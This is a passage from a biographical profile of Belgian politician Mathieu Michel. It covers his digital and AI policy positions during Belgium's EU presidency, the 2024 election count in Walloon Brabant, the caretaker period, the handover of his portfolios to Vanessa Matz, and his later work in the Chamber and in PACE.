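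Their main message was that the EU should apply its existing rules before writing many more. *EU27 want a next legislative cycle with more implementation* (Stieffatre) reports that Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, told ministers they were late. Sixteen countries had still not named a coordinator for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The conclusions also left out the Commission's recent white paper on telecoms because several governments opposed it.

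Roberto Viola, the Commission's top official for digital policy, congratulated Belgium on completing all the remaining major digital files and said it had not been easy. He was praising the whole presidency, so Michel can claim only part of the credit.

### Age checks and the Louvain-la-Neuve declaration

Michel's most personal project during the presidency was online age verification. He said he had concluded during the negotiations on the Digital Services Act (DSA) that legal duties were not enough without the technology to carry them out. He made age verification a priority, and all 27 member states adopted a declaration on it in Louvain-la-Neuve.

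Michel told the Chamber committee in December 2024 that the declaration was a commitment to a common system of age checks for all harmful content, not just pornography. He said the Commission had then immediately invited bids for a system that would work across borders. He described Europe as building the lock and Belgium as having already made the key, its MyGov.be wallet, though the wallet's age check was still in development at that point. Nuino supported the European approach but said the real test would be whether the EU enforced the DSA.

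Two MPs then asked Michel about social media. Australia had just announced a minimum age of 16, and Funda Oru, a Flemish socialist, wanted to know whether Belgium should raise its limit from 13. She pointed out that children could easily enter a false date of birth. Sophie Thémont, a French-speaking Socialist, cited the World Health Organization's finding that 11% of adolescents showed signs of problematic social media use, up from 7% four years earlier.

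Michel answered that the issue was whether young people gave informed consent, not the age itself. He treated the limit as a matter of data protection because it set the age at which they could decide who may use their personal data. As a liberal he favoured free choice and education, and he had long called for courses in digital citizenship. He said any higher limit would have to allow for young people's need to socialise and learn, and that the decision belonged to the parliaments of the Communities, the European Parliament and society at large. He concluded that limiting access to platforms by age would not solve the problem, and that making platforms more responsible and checking ages properly would do more.

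Michel's position is less contradictory than it may sound, because he wanted to keep minors away from particular content without shutting them out of a whole service where they also meet friends. But Oru complained that social media themselves expose children to violence, bullying and dangerous challenges, so the content and the service are hard to separate. Reliable age checks would also make a minimum age much easier to enforce, which removes one of the main practical objections to a ban. Michel's remaining argument, about freedom and young people's needs, is serious, but he did not weigh it against the evidence on mental health. He also gave no figures when Thémont asked how many minors used social media and how many evaded the age limit.

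### His views on AI

When the Council adopted the AI Act, Michel said the law balanced encouraging a fast-changing technology with respecting citizens' fundamental rights, according to Belga News Agency's *EU's AI Act gets green light*. He made the same case to MPs that December, calling transparency fundamental to the trust the Act was meant to create.

He was cautious about facial recognition. In November 2023 Verduyckt asked about Poppy, a car-sharing company that used the technology to keep out customers it had banned for speeding. Michel said EU privacy law prohibits processing biometric data in principle, with limited exceptions, and that the Data Protection Authority would have to judge the case. He called for extreme vigilance and was glad that the AI Act would treat facial recognition as high-risk.

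He was more flexible about the police. He said Belgium could not accept a blanket ban because the police needed adequate tools against serious crimes such as terrorism. It wanted strict but "pragmatic" conditions instead. The final law allows exceptions for live biometric identification in public places. Austria supported the Act but objected in a written statement that those exceptions went too far and that several other biometric uses should also be banned.

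Michel also wanted light rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. He did not rule out new obligations for their developers, but wanted them limited to transparency and proportionate to risk, and he warned that over-regulation would hold back innovation. The Act went further by also requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But Michel also wanted more powers at European level and a European agency for algorithms.

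Michel mostly explained the law when asked about deepfakes. In December 2024, Dieter Keuten, of the far-right Vlaams Belang, asked him about criminals who clone voices to get into bank accounts. Michel replied that, as far as he knew, no Belgian bank relied on voice recognition alone to identify customers, and he advised against using it because it was too easy to attack. The AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to label them, with lighter rules for art and satire. Keuten also asked whether Michel agreed with classing deepfakes as low-risk, but Michel didn't give an opinion. Labelling can help honest users inform their audience, but fraudsters have every reason to leave the label off. Michel responded to that problem by saying that existing law already covered identity theft.

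He said that deepfakes in Belgium had increased considerably in 2024 and mainly involved cyberbullying, especially with fake pornography. He added that Belgium had already made it a crime to share such images without consent. The EU addressed the problem more directly in 2026, after he had left the government, by amending the AI Act to ban AI practices that generate sexual content without consent.

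He was less precise about training data. Nuino asked how the government protected citizens, artists and media companies whose work ends up in AI systems. Michel said the Act "strictly" regulated data collection and was meant to prevent indiscriminate scraping, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But the scraping ban covers only facial images collected for recognition databases. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright, a much weaker protection than his answer implied. He also pointed to people's rights over the use of their personal data under privacy law, but did not respond to the question about artists and the media.

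In these two committee sessions and his comments on the Act's adoption, Michel discussed the dangers of intrusive surveillance, misuse of personal data, fraud and sexual deepfakes, and the risk that too much regulation would drive developers out of Europe. He did not mention catastrophic risks from AI or humans losing control of it. The MPs did not ask him about these risks, so his silence does not show that he dismissed them.

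## What has he done since the 2024 elections?

Michel was still secretary of state when he stood for the Chamber on 9 June 2024, in second place on the MR's list in Walloon Brabant. The party won 35.31% of the vote there and three of the five seats, according to the Chambre des représentants' *Résultats des élections fédérales du 9 juin 2024* (2024). This was the MR's highest vote share in any constituency. The Socialists and the centrist Les Engagés won one seat each. Nationally, the MR won 20 of the 150 seats, more than any other French-speaking party.

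### His own vote

Michel received 8,263 preference votes. Florence Reuter, who headed the list, had 28,047, and Vincent Scourneau, in third place, had 9,465. Michel still ranked ahead of Scourneau among the winners because of how Belgium distributes votes within a list.

A candidate needs a set number of votes to be sure of one of the list's seats. This number is the list's total divided by its seats plus one, which came to 22,622 for the MR. Half of the ballots that name none of the main candidates then go into a pool, here 25,087 votes, and the pool tops up the candidates in list order until it runs out. The official count, SPF Intérieur's *Elections Législatives du 09 juin 2024* (2024), gives these figures for the five main candidates:

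| Place on list | Candidate | Preference votes | Votes from the pool | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Florence Reuter | 28,047 | 0 | 28,047 | Won first seat |
| 2 | Mathieu Michel | 8,263 | 14,359 | 22,622 | Won second seat |
| 3 | Vincent Scourneau | 9,465 | 10,728 | 20,193 | Won third seat |
| 4 | Patricia Lebon | 5,457 | 0 | 5,457 | Not elected |
| 5 | Anne Masson | 5,770 | 0 | 5,770 | Not elected |

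Almost two thirds of Michel's final total therefore came from people who had not voted for him by name. But on preference votes alone he would still have come third and taken the last seat, about 2,500 votes ahead of Masson.

His support was strongest near home. In the canton of Jodoigne, which covers his home town and its surroundings, he won 2,355 preference votes, not far behind Reuter's 2,953. His total was equal to 23% of the MR's vote in the canton, compared with 7% in the rest of the constituency.

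Michel was chosen on 18% of the MR ballots that named a candidate, compared with more than a third in the 2012 provincial election. The comparison is a little unfair, because he headed the list in 2012 and the head of a list usually attracts far more votes. Reuter, who headed it in 2024, got 61%. Still, nearly four years in the federal government had not made him a big draw for voters across the province.

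### MP and caretaker secretary of state

De Croo offered his government's resignation the day after the elections. His party, the Flemish liberals of Open Vld, had won only seven seats. The seven coalition parties still had a majority, with 76 of the 150 seats, but the MR negotiated with other partners. The government stayed on as a caretaker until those negotiations produced a deal almost eight months later.

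A Belgian caretaker government is legally limited to "current affairs". It can handle routine business, complete decisions that were already well advanced and act in emergencies. It should not start important new policies, because it has already resigned and the Chamber has therefore lost its main means of control, the power to bring it down. Under these limits, Michel could carry on developing MyGov.be, for example, but could not launch the laws he had failed to complete before the elections.

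Michel took his seat in the Chamber on 10 July 2024 and remained secretary of state for nearly seven more months. Belgian practice allows members of an outgoing government to sit in the Chamber until their successors take over. Article 50 of the Constitution requires an MP who accepts an appointment as minister to stop sitting until the appointment ends, and Article 104 extends the rule to secretaries of state. The rule concerns MPs who join a government, but Michel had joined his in 2020 and became an MP only after it had resigned. If the next government had appointed him, he would have had to give up his seat to a substitute for as long as he served in it.

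On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, Michel answered a Chamber committee's questions on AI and the protection of minors. The official record still listed him as secretary of state with all four portfolios (Chambre des représentants, 2024). He was speaking for the government, so his answers belong to his record in office rather than to his work as an MP.

### The handover

When Bart De Wever's government took office on 3 February 2025, Michel received no post in it, although his party, the MR, remained in the governing coalition. De Wever, of the Flemish nationalist N-VA, had reached a coalition agreement on 31 January with the MR, Les Engagés, the Flemish Christian democrats and the Flemish socialists.

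Most of his responsibilities went to Vanessa Matz of Les Engagés. *Belgium to harness AI to find criminals with first dedicated minister* (Kroet, 2025) described her as the first federal minister responsible for digitalisation, AI and privacy. Michel had also dealt with AI, but it was not part of his title, and he was a secretary of state, whereas Matz was a full minister. She also took over state property, and her other responsibilities included the civil service, public companies and science policy.

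Administrative simplification went to Vincent Van Peteghem, a Flemish Christian democrat. This separated it from digitalisation and privacy, although Michel's main simplification project, the "only once" principle, depended on both. The project gained a more senior minister but now required two ministers to agree.

On AI, the new government put more emphasis on policing. Its programme provided for wider use of smart cameras and for trials of new tools with the security services, which could include facial recognition to find convicts and suspects. The government promised a strict legal framework for the trials. Michel had taken a similar line on police use of facial recognition in 2023, so policy on this issue changed little.

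### What his successor inherited

Several of Michel's privacy projects came up again on 19 March 2025, when the Chamber's justice committee discussed Matz's plans. *Exposé d'orientation politique* (D'Haese, 2025) is the official account. Christoph D'Haese had been one of Michel's harshest critics while in opposition. With his party now leading the government, he was much friendlier to Matz, but he still had a long list of unfinished work to raise.

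The evaluation of the privacy act was still on the agenda, along with possible changes to the law, which Michel had already postponed once. D'Haese was also unhappy with the previous coalition's compromise on the Data Protection Authority. He said it had left gaps in the law that founded the authority, and asked Matz to address them in a new amending bill. New EU rules on cross-border cases were also likely to require changes to that law. The reform that had taken up much of Michel's time therefore faced revision about a year after the Chamber passed it.

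Michel's position in the dispute over the separate Flemish regulator, the Vlaamse Toezichtcommissie, had weakened. He had argued that the EU institutions recognised only the federal authority. According to D'Haese, the Constitutional Court had ruled on 16 February 2023 that a regional regulator could supervise both the GDPR's general rules and the region's own. Belgium first had to notify the European Commission of the regulator, which D'Haese said it had now done.

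Michel's other argument, that several regulators might interpret the same rules differently, was stronger. The court had also said that the regulators must cooperate and be jointly represented on the European Data Protection Board. D'Haese therefore wanted a formal cooperation agreement, which Belgium still lacked. His party has an interest in a strong Flemish regulator, but the agreement would also address Michel's concern.

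Regulatory sandboxes, on which Michel had promised a law, had made little progress either. In March 2025 D'Haese was still asking for a progress report and a timetable, though he noted that the law on the Data Protection Authority provided a framework.

Dieter Keuten, the Vlaams Belang MP who had questioned Michel about deepfakes, raised the subject again at a meeting in the European Parliament on 15 April 2026. The AI Act provides for sandboxes, where a regulator guides companies testing AI systems. Keuten complained that politicians used the term mainly to make an impression. He said that in Belgium they had mostly promised to look into the idea, and there were still no concrete results. His official report of the meeting appears in *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026).

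Keuten was in opposition and had reason to be scathing. By then Matz had been in charge for 14 months, so Michel was no longer solely responsible for the delay. Other countries also had difficulties. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who co-chaired the meeting, said that some member states had started pilot projects but that parts of their organisation might still need work. He added that only eight countries had named the authority that would be the central contact point for the AI Act, seven months after the deadline.

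Michel's work on age checks has continued in another form. In March 2025 D'Haese welcomed Matz's plan to use the EU negotiations on a law against child sexual abuse material to press for better protection of children online, including age verification. MyGov.be also continued after the change of minister.

### In the Chamber

Since February 2025 Michel has been an ordinary MP for a governing party. He has not always sat on the committees that cover his former portfolios. He was neither a full member nor a substitute on the justice committee when it published its report on Matz's privacy plans in April 2025.

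In May 2026 Michel was one of three MR substitutes on the Chamber's advisory committee on scientific and technological questions, which deals with subjects such as AI. The party's two full members were Daniel Bacquelaine and Scourneau, Michel's running mate in 2024. Substitutes have no permanent vote but can take part when a full member is absent.

Michel had spoken for Belgium in the Council of the EU when it adopted the AI Act, but Keuten represented the Chamber at the April 2026 meeting on applying it. Keuten was a natural choice because he was the advisory committee's second vice-president and Michel was only a substitute, so this was not necessarily a snub. Committee lists are also an incomplete measure of an MP's activity, since MPs can submit bills, put written questions to ministers and speak in the full Chamber.

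Since leaving the government, Michel has argued in most detail for an older cause, keeping Wallonia's directly elected provincial councils. He defended them against the plan to abolish them in his 2025 paper on the reform of the Walloon provinces. Wallonia decides on that reform, so he has no vote on it as a member of the federal parliament.

### In the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe

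Michel joined the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) on 30 September 2024, four months before he left the government, and sits with its liberal group. National parliaments choose PACE's members from their own MPs. The assembly debates human rights and democracy and adopts resolutions and recommendations, but unlike the Council of the EU, it cannot pass binding laws.

He has his own seat on the Committee on Culture, Science, Education and Media and has had one on its Sub-Committee on Youth and the Society of the Future since October 2024. Both roles fit his earlier interest in digital education and in protecting children online.

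He has a weaker position on AI, as the alternate for Christophe Lacroix, a Belgian Socialist, on the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights and the Sub-Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights. He takes part when Lacroix cannot. In January 2025 he also became the alternate for Benjamin Dalle, a Flemish Christian democrat, on the Sub-Committee on Media and Information Society. PACE still listed him in all five positions in September 2026.
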